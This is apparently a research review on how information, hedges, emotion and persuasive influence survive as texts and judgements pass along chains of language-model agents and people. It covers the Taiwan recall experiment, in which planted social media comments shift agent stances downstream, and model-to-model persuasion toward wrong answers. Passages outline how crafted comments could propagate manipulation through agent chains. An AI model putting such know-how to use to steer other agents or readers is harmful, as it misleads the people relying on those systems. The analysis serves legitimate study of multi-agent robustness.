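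Accuracy did not improve when Bu and colleagues replaced nearly all of the problem's words with blanks, so the benefit came from the problem's content and not from longer input alone.

The tax only roughly measures missing content, because a stage that can see the original problem may ignore the handoff and solve it alone. The researchers also worked almost entirely with mathematics, and the tax was smaller on the one other task they could measure cleanly, which they tried with two models. An argument for closing a high street also depends on relationships, such as which fact supports which conclusion, but it might not lose as much. A verdict without its reasons is the extreme case of a condensed handoff, and its effect on the next agent's judgement is a separate question from how much content it leaves out.

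### Lost information and persuasive effect

There is a general reason why a later agent can't reliably restore what an earlier one left out. Let S be what the source wrote, M the intermediary's message and R the receiver's version of it. If R depends on S only through M, then

I(S; R) ≤ I(S; M).

This is the *data-processing inequality*, where I stands for mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applies the inequality to a single model, whose output can't contain more information about the right answer than its prompt did. The same reasoning applies to each hop of a chain. An agent that receives only "Hassan Petrov" can't find out that the brief originally named Felix Okafor. It could guess a missing name, but a guess adds no information about the brief.

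The limit depends on the condition "only through M", so it no longer applies once the receiver can also read the original. That is why access to the original problem could help the later stages in Bu and colleagues' experiment, but rewriting the handoff again could not have restored the information it was missing.

The inequality doesn't limit how strongly a message persuades. Suppose the resident is equally likely to post an argument for closing the high street or for keeping it open. Anyone who reads the post learns which side he took (one bit of information) and his reasons. Anna passes on only "Close it" or "Keep it open", and gets his side wrong one time in five. Her message contains about 0.28 bits about which side he took and nothing about his reasons.

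But Ben trusts Anna, so her line moves him 10 points towards whichever side it supports, whereas reading the post would have moved him only 4. When the resident argues for closure, Ben moves 10 points towards it 80 per cent of the time and 10 points away 20 per cent of the time, an average of 6 points towards closure. On average, the resident therefore influences Ben more through Anna than through the post, even though Ben knows less about what the resident wrote than someone who read it.

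The inequality does rule out any effect of the resident's post on Ben if Anna sends the same line whatever the resident posts, because her message then contains no information about the post. Her message may still change Ben's mind, but the post did not cause the change, so the induced shift is zero.

### What survives when agents choose the important parts

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave their agents more freedom than Zeng did, telling each to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". The researchers ran chains of 100 Gemini 3.0 Flash agents and repeated each chain 100 times. At the end of each chain, one more call rewrote the text for a human reader.

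The first text was an invented 195-word news story about a city renovating its libraries, with 26 details that the researchers could track. On average, about nine of the details (34 per cent) survived, and the text shrank to about 50 words. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 hops, after which the text was fairly stable. The final rewrite for a human reader restored almost none of the lost detail.

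Every chain kept the name of the city, half kept the name of the council, about a third kept the vote count, and fewer than a quarter kept the typical percentage or quotation. Hedges such as "likely to increase" were among the first details to disappear. Half of them were gone after a single hop, so the length of the chain can't explain their loss. The contrast with Zeng's results is more likely due to the instruction to choose what was important, though the models and texts also differed.

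Relayed texts lose hedges, but in a second experiment only the tentative ones came to sound more certain, while the confident ones came to sound less so. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely sure. The versions scored between 2.4 and 7.2 for assertiveness on a scale from 0 to 10, but after 100 hops all ten were close to 4.4. A persuader's exaggerated certainty may therefore not last, while a speculative claim may reach readers sounding reasonably well established.

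Balanced texts became somewhat less balanced as models passed them on. One text set out three views of how organisations should use personal data, and on average fewer than one was still recognisable in the final versions. The researchers counted a view as present only if at least two words from a list appeared, so they may have missed some good paraphrases. The final versions took sides only slightly more than the original did. They tended to replace "some people think this, others think that" with a general framework for looking at the issue.

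The researchers also tested which arguments remain after a language model passes on a text containing several. They wrote texts on two disputes, one over building flats in areas of single-family houses and the other over a controversial speaker at a university. Each text had a strong and a weak argument for each side. A strong argument was one that people readily think of and find relevant, such as the cost of housing. A weak argument, such as one about how planning decisions are made, could be just as valid but comes to mind less easily.

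The final texts in the chains contained 25 per cent of the tracked content from the strong arguments and 14 per cent from the weak ones. When the agents relayed each argument on its own, the strong ones had little or no advantage. The agents preserved arguments for and against each proposal about equally well, so they did not consistently favour one side. A persuader whose argument is already familiar would still benefit, because the agents would be more likely to drop his rivals' less obvious objections.

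Messages also lost emotional intensity as language models passed them on. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote several social media posts about the same change of job. The emotional intensity of the most intense post fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale. Another language model judged which emotion dominated each post. Anger, anxiety and joy each remained dominant in at least 89 per cent of chains, but disgust did so in only 4 per cent, and hope or anxiety usually replaced it.

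Anxiety and anger disappeared from more chains when the model did the final rewrite for a human reader than during the 100 hops between agents before it. Anxiety had lasted in 96 per cent of chains but remained in only 27 per cent after the rewrite, and anger fell from 94 to 59 per cent. Most of the posts that changed became hopeful.

People's retellings about triclosan and nuclear energy, by contrast, became more alarming. But Perez and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models favoured negative information much as people do, so whether a model's retelling becomes calmer or more alarming may depend on the model and the subject as well as the instruction.

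### AI summaries of the news

Most people who read a machine's version of a text are only one step from the original. Several web browsers, for example, can now summarise a news article for someone who has it open. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets, had three browsers summarise each one, and used language models and other software to compare the summaries with the articles.

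On average, the article supported 82.8 per cent of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5 per cent. It neither confirmed nor ruled out the remaining 14.7 per cent, often because the browser had added background information or worded a point loosely. Microsoft Edge was the most accurate, with 88.3 per cent of sentences supported, and Google Chrome was the least, with 76.6 per cent. Perplexity's Comet was between the two.

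The summaries were also milder than the articles. They toned down anger for 56 per cent of the articles that expressed it and added it for 2 per cent of those that did not. They toned down fear less often, for 21 per cent of the articles that expressed it, and added it for 12 per cent of the others.

The browsers produced a less slanted summary for about 31 per cent of the articles with a left-wing or right-wing slant. This reduction looks real, although mistakes in the software's labelling could account for some of it. If random mistakes explained all of it, about as many neutral articles should have gained a slant as slanted ones lost it. The percentages Xia and colleagues report imply that the average browser reduced the slant of roughly 1,650 articles and added a slant to about 440 neutral ones.

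The browsers toned down 41 per cent of the articles favourable to Republicans but only 23 per cent of those hostile to them. For Democrats, the two figures were almost the same. Edge also reduced the slant of 53 per cent of right-wing articles, compared with 34 per cent of left-wing ones. After reading a sample, Xia and colleagues suggested that the difference between the parties may reflect how articles express praise and criticism. Opinionated words are easier to cut from a summary than a damaging fact that is the story's main point.

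Xia and colleagues scored only the texts, so they did not test whether these toned-down summaries make partisan news less influential. A calmer version could have less effect on opinion, but it may also persuade somebody who would have distrusted an angry one.

### What readers make of the relayed version

Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 participants for each of their five kinds of text to see how relayed texts affect people. Some participants read the original, while others read a version that had been through 100 agents and the final rewrite. The table gives some of the average ratings, all on scales from 1 to 7.

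| Text and question | Original | Relayed version |
|---|---|---|
| Tentative text on sweeteners: is it convincing? | 3.28 | 4.32 |
| Tentative text: would you use sweeteners? | 2.93 | 2.53 |
| Confident text on sweeteners: is it convincing? | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Confident text: would you use sweeteners? | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| University speaker: does the text treat both sides fairly? | 6.46 | 4.46 |
| University speaker: do you support the invitation? | 4.84 | 4.71 |
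| Intense emotional post: does it feel genuine? | 6.02 | 4.74 |
| Intense emotional post: would you share it? | 2.54 | 2.53 |

People judged the relayed texts quite differently from the originals. They found both relayed texts about sweeteners more convincing, credible and trustworthy. They found the relayed text about the speaker less fair, which was reasonable because it had lost most of the detail of its arguments. The emotional post felt less genuine after it was relayed. So did a much less emotional post, whose rating for genuineness fell from 5.25 to 3.72, although people's willingness to share it rose from 2.20 to 2.80.

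People's intentions, and what they wanted others to do, changed much less. Readers found the relayed text about sweeteners more convincing but were no keener to use them. Relaying the tentative text may even have made them less keen, as the score fell from 2.93 to 2.53, though the drop could be chance. Readers of the library story answered 42 per cent of factual questions correctly after the relayed version, compared with 81 per cent after the original, but their support for the renovation did not differ significantly.

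These results do not establish that the relayed texts were as persuasive as the originals. The texts about the libraries and the speaker gave both sides, so neither version was likely to move the average reader much. There were also too few participants to rule out a modest difference. For the speaker, the reported result is compatible with support being anywhere from about half a point lower to about a quarter of a point higher after the relayed version than after the original.

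Readers' other answers suggest that the relayed text about the speaker did affect how they thought about the issue. They were less confident of their own position (4.61 compared with 5.31). The weight they gave to safety, one of the arguments against the invitation, rose from 4.00 to 4.43 on a five-point scale. Their average support hardly moved, but being less sure and more worried about safety might change how they respond to the next argument.

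Ghafouri and Ferrara had no comparison group that read neither version, so we don't know how much either one changed readers' intentions. If the original text about sweeteners changed nobody's intentions, a relayed version with no effect would match it. A better test would start with a message that argues for one side and include people who read neither version, like the first group in the high-street example.

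## How a receiver weighs a passed-on opinion against its own evidence

An agent that receives another agent's verdict often has its own evidence on the same question. It can repeat the verdict, ignore it or settle somewhere in between, and its choice affects how far a persuader's influence spreads.

Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, found that ten social media comments changed the judgement of the agent that read them, and that a little under half of that change remained after two handoffs. They explain the loss as *re-anchoring*, a receiver's partial return from an inherited stance to the one its own evidence implies. The evidence for the loss is good, but re-anchoring is not the only plausible explanation.

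### Ten comments and a chain of three agents

In the summer of 2025, voters in Taiwan decided whether to remove 31 legislators and a mayor from office before their terms ended. Hsu and colleagues used each of these 32 recalls as a test case. An agent played a political commentator and judged whether voters should recall the official. It gave a stance from -3 (strongly against recall) to 3 (strongly in favour), a confidence figure and a short reason. The researchers rescaled the stance to run from -1 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.33.

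The three agents in a chain worked one after another:

1. The first agent judged the case from the official evidence, which consisted of Wikipedia pages on the recalls and 7,108 posts from the officials' own Facebook pages.
2. The second agent read the same evidence and the first agent's stance, confidence and reason, then gave its own judgement.
3. The third agent read the evidence and the second agent's answer, but nothing from the first.

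The persuasive content was ten real comments from the social network Threads, eight supporting recall and two opposing it. The comments were not tailored to individual officials. Each chain ran in three versions: nobody saw the comments, only the first agent saw them, or all three agents did. In another test, the first agent saw a mirrored set, with eight comments against recall and two in favour.

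The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their training data ended before the votes, so they could not have memorised the results. For each official, the researchers ran the models in all six orders, plus three chains that each used a single model. Every model therefore appeared equally often in every position, so differences between the first and third agents can't come from a different mix of models in those positions.

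The chain without comments is the matched run for calculating the induced shift. It shows what the first agent would have told the second without the comments, so it serves as a baseline, like Anna's thoughts before she saw the post in the high-street example.

### How far the comments moved the first agent

Without the comments, all three models leaned against recall. The table gives the first agent's average stances and induced shifts. Small mismatches are due to rounding.

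| Model reading the comments | Stance without comments | Stance with pro-recall comments | Shift from pro-recall comments | Shift from anti-recall comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | -0.11 | +0.16 | +0.28 | -0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | -0.36 | -0.19 | +0.17 | -0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | -0.06 | 0.00 | +0.07 | -0.05 |
| All three | -0.18 | -0.01 | +0.17 | -0.07 |

The pro-recall comments shifted the models' opinions toward recall by 0.171 overall (before rounding), or about half a step on the seven-point scale. This almost cancelled their average lean against recall, and Claude moved from mild opposition to mild support.

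Claude's shift was roughly four times Gemini's, so which model reads untrusted content may matter a great deal. The ratio is uncertain because Gemini's shift was small enough to be due to chance, and a slightly different value for that shift would change the ratio a lot.

More extreme comments had a larger effect, but adding more comments did not increase it. Ten comments with an extreme tone moved the first agent by +0.205, compared with +0.104 for ten mild ones. The shift was 0.076 smaller with fifty comments than with ten, and a hundred made no significant difference.

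The main results depend on one set of ten comments. The error estimates show how much the effect varied between officials, but not how much it might change with another ten comments from the same campaign. The extreme and mild sets both moved agents towards recall, which makes it less likely that the direction of the effect was due to chance.

### How much reached the other agents

When only the first agent read the comments, the other two had no indication that the comments existed. Their stances still shifted, by +0.105 for the second agent and +0.078 for the third, even though the first agent's reasons hardly ever repeated a claim from the comments. These shifts were 61 and 46 per cent as large as the first agent's.

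Showing the comments to every agent increased the shift at the second and third agents by an average of 0.032, from +0.091 to about +0.12. These agents, which also received a relayed judgement, still moved less than a first agent, which read only the comments and shifted by +0.171. The relayed judgement apparently had a moderating effect, even though the comments had influenced it too. In the high-street example, by contrast, people who got both the post and the summary moved slightly more than those who read only the post.

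Hsu and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of models in the chain "does not matter at all", which is a stronger claim than their data support. The second and third agents shifted by an average of +0.116 in single-model chains and +0.079 in mixed chains. The difference could be chance, but compared with mixed chains, the results are compatible with anything from a slightly smaller shift in single-model chains to one more than twice as large.

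Individual handoffs also suggest that it matters whether the sender and receiver are the same model. Among receivers whose own reading of the evidence differed from the stance they inherited, 76 per cent repeated that stance when the sender was the same model, compared with 53 per cent when it was a different one. The prompt described the sender only as "a previous commentator", so receivers could not have favoured a model by name. A model may be more likely to accept the kind of reason it would write itself.

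### Which part of the handoff matters

The first agent's message contained a stance, a confidence figure and a reason. The researchers repeated the chains with shorter handoffs to find out which of these influenced the next agent. They measured the results as *drift*, an agent's stance minus the stance the same model gives from the official evidence alone.

| What each agent passed on | Average drift of the second and third agents |
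|---|---|
| Stance, confidence and reason | +0.097 |
| Reason alone | +0.067 |
| Stance and confidence alone | +0.021 |

The written reason contributed more to the drift than the numbers for stance and confidence did. Drift fell by almost four fifths when the receiver got only those numbers, but by less than a third when it got only the reason.

Drift is a less reliable measure than the induced shift because an agent may also drift after hearing from a predecessor that never saw any comments. The two shorter handoffs had no matching comment-free chains to check for this. But for the full handoff, drift (+0.097) and induced shift (+0.091) were nearly the same, so the missing comparison probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

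In Bu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, condensed handoffs did harm because they left out what the next stage needed. In Hsu and colleagues' study, leaving out the reason blocked most of the manipulation. It might also prevent an agent from learning about a real flaw its predecessor had found in the evidence, but Hsu and colleagues did not test this.

It is also unclear what in the reason persuaded the receivers. A reason can contain an argument, emotive wording, or a verdict, such as that voters should remove the official. Removing every verdict from the reasons while keeping the arguments would help separate these effects.

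The instructions may also have weakened the influence. Every relayed message came with the note "for reference only; form your own judgment from the evidence". That note makes a bare number easy to disregard, and some of the apparent re-anchoring may be agents following the instruction. The experiment included no chains without the note. In a system that tells agents to build on earlier work, much more of the shift might persist.

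### A weighted average of two opinions

In *Social influence and opinions* (1990), the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen describe their widely used model of how people combine their own opinions with other people's. In the model, people repeatedly adjust their opinions to those around them, but whatever gave them their first opinion continues to influence them. A group can therefore settle into lasting disagreement.

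The simplest version has one person influencing another without being influenced in return:

stance = (1 - *w*) × own reading + *w* × inherited stance

Here *w* is the weight on the inherited stance, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for copying it. Suppose Ben's own reading of the case for closing the high street puts him at 40 out of 100, and Anna tells him she is at 70. If *w* is 0.6, Ben ends up at 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 70 = 58, having moved 18 of the 30 points towards her, or 60 per cent. If she had been at 50, he would have moved 6 of the 10 points, which is also 60 per cent.

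In the full model, Ben updates his opinion over several rounds. Suppose that in each round he gives 37.5 per cent of the weight to Anna's opinion, 37.5 per cent to his own current opinion and 25 per cent to his first opinion. He moves to 51.25 after one round and eventually settles at 58. His final *w* is the weight on Anna's opinion divided by the combined weight on her opinion and his first opinion, or 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6. The agents in the recall experiment answered only once, so their *w* is the weight in that single reply.

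Moussaïd and colleagues estimated from the triclosan conversations that people move about 45 per cent of the way towards a message, which corresponds to a *w* of 0.45.

Hsu and colleagues describe their chains in terms of this model but do not estimate a constant *w*. The following calculations are not theirs, and use only the averages they published. A receiver's own reading of the official evidence is the same whether or not the first agent saw the comments, so it cancels out when one chain is subtracted from the other. What remains is

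induced shift at one agent = *w* × induced shift at the agent before it.

For the pro-recall comments, *w* at the first handoff is 0.105 / 0.171 = 0.61. If *w* stays the same, the third agent's shift should be 0.61 × 0.105, or +0.064. The table shows the same calculation for the anti-recall comments, where *w* is 0.88.

| Comments shown to the first agent | Shift at first agent | Shift at second agent | Predicted shift at third agent | Observed shift at third agent |
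|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly pro-recall | +0.171 | +0.105 | +0.064 | +0.078 |
| Mostly anti-recall | -0.066 | -0.058 | -0.051 | -0.047 |

The model slightly underestimates the shift for the pro-recall comments and slightly overestimates it for the anti-recall comments. The p-value for the average pro-recall shift at the second and third agents implies a standard error of about 0.02, so a miss of 0.014 could easily be due to chance.

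A longer chain would be a better test. The first pro-recall handoff kept 61 per cent of the shift and the second kept 74 per cent. A seventh agent's shift would be about +0.011 if each later handoff kept 61 per cent, or about +0.024 if each kept 74 per cent. In either case the comments' influence would eventually disappear, much as the source's position does when a chain drifts towards a shared prior.

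The weighted-average model is less accurate when every agent reads the comments. On average, the comments move a receiver's own reading by +0.171, and the first agent's judgement has moved by the same amount. Any weighted average of these shifts is also +0.171, so the model predicts that shift for both the second and third agents. The observed average was only about +0.12. Reading a relayed judgement seems to make agents pay less attention to the comments, an effect the model does not include.

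### What individual receivers did

The average shift could fall because every receiver moves partway back to its own reading of the evidence, or because some copy the inherited stance and others reject it. Hsu and colleagues examined 576 handoffs from the chains in which only the first agent read the pro-recall comments. In 366 of them, the receiver inherited a stance that differed from its own reading. Receivers repeated the inherited stance in 58 per cent of these cases and returned exactly to their own reading in 22 per cent. Most therefore did not average the two, so *w* better describes receivers as a group than any one receiver. This is partly because the scale is coarse, and an agent can't choose a midpoint between two neighbouring steps.

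On average, receivers moved 24 per cent of the way from the opinion they inherited to their own reading of the evidence. The *w* of 0.76 that this seems to imply is not directly comparable with the 0.61 from the first handoff, which covers every chain and concerns only the change that the comments caused. The 24 per cent covers only receivers that disagreed with what they inherited, and much of that disagreement would have existed without any comments, because the models read the same evidence differently.

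Suppose GPT-4.1 normally opposes a recall by one step, the comments move it to neutral, and Gemini's own reading is also neutral. The two opinions already match, so Gemini has no gap to close and this handoff doesn't count towards the 24 per cent. It does count towards the induced shift, because Gemini might have ended up slightly against the recall if it had received GPT-4.1's usual opinion instead.

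The two figures also average differently. Suppose one receiver inherits a stance one step from its own reading and returns to that reading, while another inherits a stance three steps away and keeps it. The average of their individual recovery rates is 50 per cent, since one recovered everything and the other nothing. But together they recovered one of the four steps, or 25 per cent.

If *w* is constant, receivers should also correct the same share of a large gap between the two stances as of a small one. The average correction was 0.128 when the stances were one step apart and 0.222 when they were at least three steps apart. If these corrections use the same -1 to 1 scale as the other results, receivers corrected 38 per cent of a one-step gap but at most 22 per cent of the larger gaps.

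Receivers corrected an inherited stance more when it was further from their own reading of the evidence. The corrections grew more slowly than the distance, although Hsu and colleagues write that receivers discount the stance in proportion to it. A larger share of a persuader's effect might therefore survive when the persuader moves the first agent a long way, but part of the distance comes from ordinary disagreement between models.

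Another reason to doubt a single *w* is that an agent may interpret a message differently from how the sender meant it. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the stances that messages were meant to express with the stances recovered from them. All four models changed the stances. The two GPT models exaggerated them in both directions, Llama shifted them all downwards, and Claude amplified mainly the negative ones. If a receiver reads a mild objection as a strong one, it will seem to give the objection too much weight even if it follows the formula exactly.

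### Own evidence or default opinion

Receivers that seem to return to their own reading of the evidence may instead be returning to an opinion the model tends to give regardless of the case. In the recall experiment, for example, GPT-4.1's stance without comments averaged -0.36. If the model moved towards -0.36 after every relayed message, it would often also move towards its reading of the particular official. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these explanations.

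In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) assigned opinions to pairs of language model agents and had them discuss subjects from climate change to pizza. For most of the six models, the strongest influence was a pull towards the model's default opinion on the subject, followed by the other agent's opinion. Opinions mostly settled within one or two rounds.

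The researchers also trained versions of one model on Telegram messages expressing different opinions about climate change. Each version's conversations then converged on an opinion closer to the one in its training messages. This is fairly direct evidence that a default learned in training can determine where a discussion ends up.

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) tested the Friedkin and Johnsen model on groups of 30 LLM agents. The researchers gave each agent a starting opinion on climate change, vaccines or gun control, let the agents exchange posts, and checked which formulas best predicted the opinions in new runs. Adding a pull towards each agent's starting opinion barely improved on plain averaging, but adding a pull towards one default opinion, shared by all agents using the same language model, reduced the error in predicting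 the group's average opinion by up to 88 per cent.

The weights for Llama 3.1 on climate change show how strong this pull can be. At each step, an agent's new opinion was 65 per cent its current opinion, 31 per cent the default, 2 per cent its neighbours' opinions and 2 per cent its starting opinion. The default was +0.68 on a scale from -1 to 1. With these weights, the starting opinion would hardly matter, since a group that started at -1 would eventually settle at about +0.57 and one that started at +1 at about +0.70.

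Llama 3.1 was an extreme case, and neighbours had more influence in most of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 results. Probine and colleagues also warn that their default term may partly reflect the prompts or how they measured opinions from the posts.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about the Friedkin and Johnsen model in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*. Their agents answered multiple-choice questions and discussed them for ten rounds, reporting a probability for each option in each round. The model explained 85 to 98 per cent of the variation in these probabilities when fitted to all ten rounds. When fitted only to the first seven, it still explained 77 to 97 per cent of the variation in the last three.

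These last rounds may have been easy to predict, since opinions in such groups usually settle in fewer than ten rounds. A good fit also doesn't prove that the pull towards the starting opinion is necessary, because a simpler formula might fit nearly as well.

The two studies may disagree because "starting opinion" meant different things in each. Abedini and colleagues' agents worked out their own first answers, so a pull towards the first answer is nearly the same as a pull towards the model's default. Probine and colleagues assigned starting opinions that could be far from the default, so they could separate the two pulls, and they found that the default mattered much more. But the assigned opinions came with no supporting evidence, whereas each agent in the recall experiment had a large file of it. Probine and colleagues' result therefore makes the default explanation more plausible for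 the recall experiment but doesn't establish it.

The recall data could help decide between the explanations. Suppose GPT-4.1 opposes recall by about one step on average, but the evidence on one official leads it to favour recall by one step. If it moves towards recall after receiving a neutral judgement, it is probably responding to the evidence on that official. If it moves against recall, it is probably returning to its default. With enough such cases, the researchers could compare the two effects directly.

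Whether receivers reread the evidence or return to a default wouldn't change the measured fall from +0.171 to +0.078, but it would change its interpretation. Receivers that reread the evidence could preserve a sound judgement while weakening a manipulated one, whereas those that return to a default would weaken both.

### How far the result extends

Two handoffs are enough to show that the shift declines, but not where the decline ends. The third agent's shift was still statistically significant, so Hsu and colleagues claim only that agents move towards their own reading, not that they reach it.

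The results for the anti-recall comments are weaker. These comments moved the first agent by only -0.066, which could be chance, although the average shift further down the chain was statistically significant. Of the initial shift, 71 per cent reached the third agent, compared with 46 per cent for the pro-recall comments, but this difference may just be noise around a small effect. The researchers had also removed off-topic and unclear comments from the anti-recall set but not from the pro-recall one, so the two results aren't fairly comparable.

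All the chains dealt with one political subject in Traditional Chinese, and the comments came from an ordinary campaign whose participants were not trying to influence a chain of agents. Someone who knew how the system worked could write comments designed to make the first agent produce a persuasive reason, since the reason had most of the influence on the next agent. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect of such an attack would be passed down the chain.

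It also doesn't show what happens when receivers have little evidence of their own. Every agent here could read the complete official file, whereas many agents in practical systems see only the previous agent's message, as in Zeng's copying experiment. Relying on its own evidence can still bias a receiver's judgement, even when the file is complete. The file here included thousands of posts by the officials facing recall, which may be one reason the models leaned against removing them.

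## When an intermediary persuades as well as the source

An intermediary can pass on only part of a source's persuasive effect and still move the recipient more than the source would have directly. In the recall experiment, the pro-recall comments moved Claude by +0.28 but Gemini by only +0.07. Averaged over all pairs of models, the second agent's shift was 61 per cent of the first agent's. If that ratio held when Claude passed its judgement to Gemini, Gemini would move by 0.61 × 0.28, or +0.17. That is less than Claude moved, but more than twice Gemini's direct response to the comments. The true ratio for this pair could be quite different from the average.

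A persuader choosing between the two routes therefore needs to know how the same receiver would respond to each.

### Talking with people who watched

*No Need to Watch* (Druckman, Levendusky and McLain, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment on partisan media, which openly favour one political party. Some people watched a partisan programme without discussing it, while others did not watch it but talked with people who had. Those who only talked ended up with opinions much like those of people who only watched, and sometimes their opinions moved further. The effect depended on whether the discussion group contained supporters of one party or a mixture.

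The finding matters because partisan programmes have fairly small audiences. If viewers can persuade their acquaintances, a study of viewers alone will miss some of a programme's influence. Druckman and colleagues conclude that discussion can amplify a partisan message as well as transmit it, but add that the extent of this outside the laboratory "is not clear". In ordinary life, people can change the subject or never discuss politics.

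A discussion also contains more than a relayed message. Unlike somebody who watches a programme alone, who hears its case once and can't question it, somebody in a group hears several people, can raise an objection and get an answer, and can see which way the others are leaning. Any of these could make up for what the viewers forgot or left out. The viewers also bring opinions of their own, as Anna did in the high-street example.

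Different comparison groups could separate these influences. A discussion among people who had not seen the programme would show how much talking alone changes opinions. If people instead heard one viewer's account and could not reply, the number of viewers and their answers to objections could not affect the result. If viewers stated only their positions, listeners would still face social pressure without hearing any arguments.

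In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025), participants had a text conversation with an AI persuader and a second AI agent, which the persuader was also trying to convince. People changed their attitudes more when the second agent gave in than when it held out, and they became more accepting at the moment it gave in. The effect was greatest when the conversation had begun with an icebreaker. All four versions of the experiment included the second agent, so the results can't show whether its giving in increased attitude change, its holding out reduced it, or both.

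Knowing that other people have heard a message may also affect opinion. *How Does Media Influence Social Norms* reports a study in Mexico in which people heard a radio programme about violence against women either privately or as a public broadcast. The study found no evidence that the programme's content alone persuaded individuals. The social side of the broadcast, which let listeners know what others were learning, increased rejection of violence and support for gender equality, but also made people more pessimistic about whether violence would decline. Members of a discussion group also know that others have heard the message, so some of their opinion change may be an adjustment to what they think the group now believes.

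### Peers who never saw the message

*Mass communication, social influence, and consumer behavior* (2013) tested for relayed effects in two field experiments, one with 77 participants and 261 of their peers, the other with 97 participants and 289 peers. The peers had not seen the advertising message themselves, but the results suggest that it changed their behaviour as consumers of media, and that the effect was larger when the person who had seen it was an opinion leader.

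The advertisement appeared to influence peers through the participants' behaviour, which could happen without anybody repeating the advertisement. If Anna starts reading a new magazine because of an advert, Ben may pick it up at her house and never learn what the advert claimed. Anna would then be an intermediary who relayed an example of what to do but none of the advertiser's arguments.

The 261 peers also provide less information than 261 unrelated people would, because each participant had about three peers and friends of the same person probably resemble one another. The experiments support an indirect effect on behaviour, but they do not establish that it equalled the direct effect.

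Behaviour also can't be used as a measure of opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation. Models told to use information changed attitudes more than models given other instructions, but they didn't change behaviour more. An advertisement could similarly spread a habit among friends without changing what any of them thinks of the product.

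There is also a theoretical case for amplification. *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (2025) models a sender who gives private messages to several people in a fixed network, where some of them learn what others received. Under certain conditions, more communication among the receivers strictly increases the sender's gain, although one would expect sharing to make them harder to manipulate. The model shows that amplification is possible, but not how often real networks meet the conditions.

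### Chains of persuading agents

In *Disagreements in Reasoning*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested direct and relayed persuasion between language models. They measured the *persuasion rate*, the share of cases in which a receiver adopts the position the persuader argued for.

Some tests used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The researchers kept only the questions that the receiver had initially answered correctly, placed the right answer at option A, and had the persuader argue for the wrong answer at option D. Other tests used 1,000 debatable claims, which a receiver could support, oppose or be neutral about. The persuader tried to move the receiver one step from its initial position, so a receiver that supported a claim counted as persuaded if it became neutral.

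In a chain, the source first tried to persuade the intermediary. The intermediary then wrote its own argument to the receiver, in favour of whatever position it now held. Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan-7B, a small model from Tencent, in 54.2 per cent of cases when it argued directly. When Llama-3-8B, a weaker model than Qwen, was the intermediary, the rate fell to 19.6 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that Llama often accepted the conclusion but couldn't reconstruct the reasoning needed to convince Hunyuan. The chain's rate alone can't establish this, because it combines two things:

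chain persuasion rate = *a* × *s*.

Here *a* is the share of cases in which the intermediary accepts the source's position, and *s* is the share of those cases in which it then persuades the receiver. The formula leaves out receivers that reach the position for some other reason. If Llama argued as well as Qwen, *s* would be 54.2 per cent, and an acceptance rate of 36 per cent would be enough to reduce the chain's success rate to 19.6 per cent. If Llama instead accepted Qwen's position 90 per cent of the time, *s* would have to be about 22 per cent to give the same result, and weak arguments would explain most of the loss.

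Other results from the same study count against both explanations. Weaker models were generally easier to persuade, which makes frequent refusals by Llama less likely. They were also not much worse at persuading others, so it would be odd for Llama's arguments to fail so badly. Separate figures for *a* and *s* would show which explanation is right.

### Is a gain of 1.6 points real?

Zhao and colleagues also report a chain that did slightly better than direct persuasion. The source was Hunyuan in its "thinking" mode, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and the receiver was Hunyuan with that mode off. On debatable claims, direct persuasion succeeded in 63.9 per cent of cases, compared with 65.5 per cent when the message went through Llama.

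This gain is too small to show that the relay helped. There is no separate count of items for the chains, but if both rates cover all 1,000 claims, 1.6 points is a difference of only 16 claims. If the two runs were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.639 × 0.361 / 1,000 + 0.655 × 0.345 / 1,000) = 0.021,

or 2.1 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from a loss of about 2.6 points to a gain of about 5.8.

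Using the same claims in both runs makes the comparison more precise, but probably not enough to make the net gain of 16 statistically significant. The gain would be significant only if the two runs had different outcomes on at most 66 claims, for example 41 where only the relay succeeded and 25 where only the direct argument did. The outcomes probably differed on more claims than that, because the receiver read a different argument in each run and its answers vary partly at random. The researchers also chose this chain as an example from many combinations of models, some of which would beat direct persuasion by luck.

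This relay seems to have done about as well as the source. That is notable because Llama had to accept the position before it could argue for it. If Llama accepted it in 90 per cent of cases, it must have persuaded Hunyuan in about 73 per cent of those.

### Longer chains

The appendix contains much larger gains. In these tests, the source was always Llama-3-8B and the final receiver was always DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Zhao and colleagues chose the intermediaries from Qwen2.5-7B and Hunyuan-7B, which ran with or without its thinking mode.

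| Hops from Llama-3-8B to DeepSeek-R1 | Persuasion rate, debatable claims | Persuasion rate, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct) | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 23.5% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 8.2% |
| 3, with the intermediaries in the other order | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 21.2% | 5.7% |

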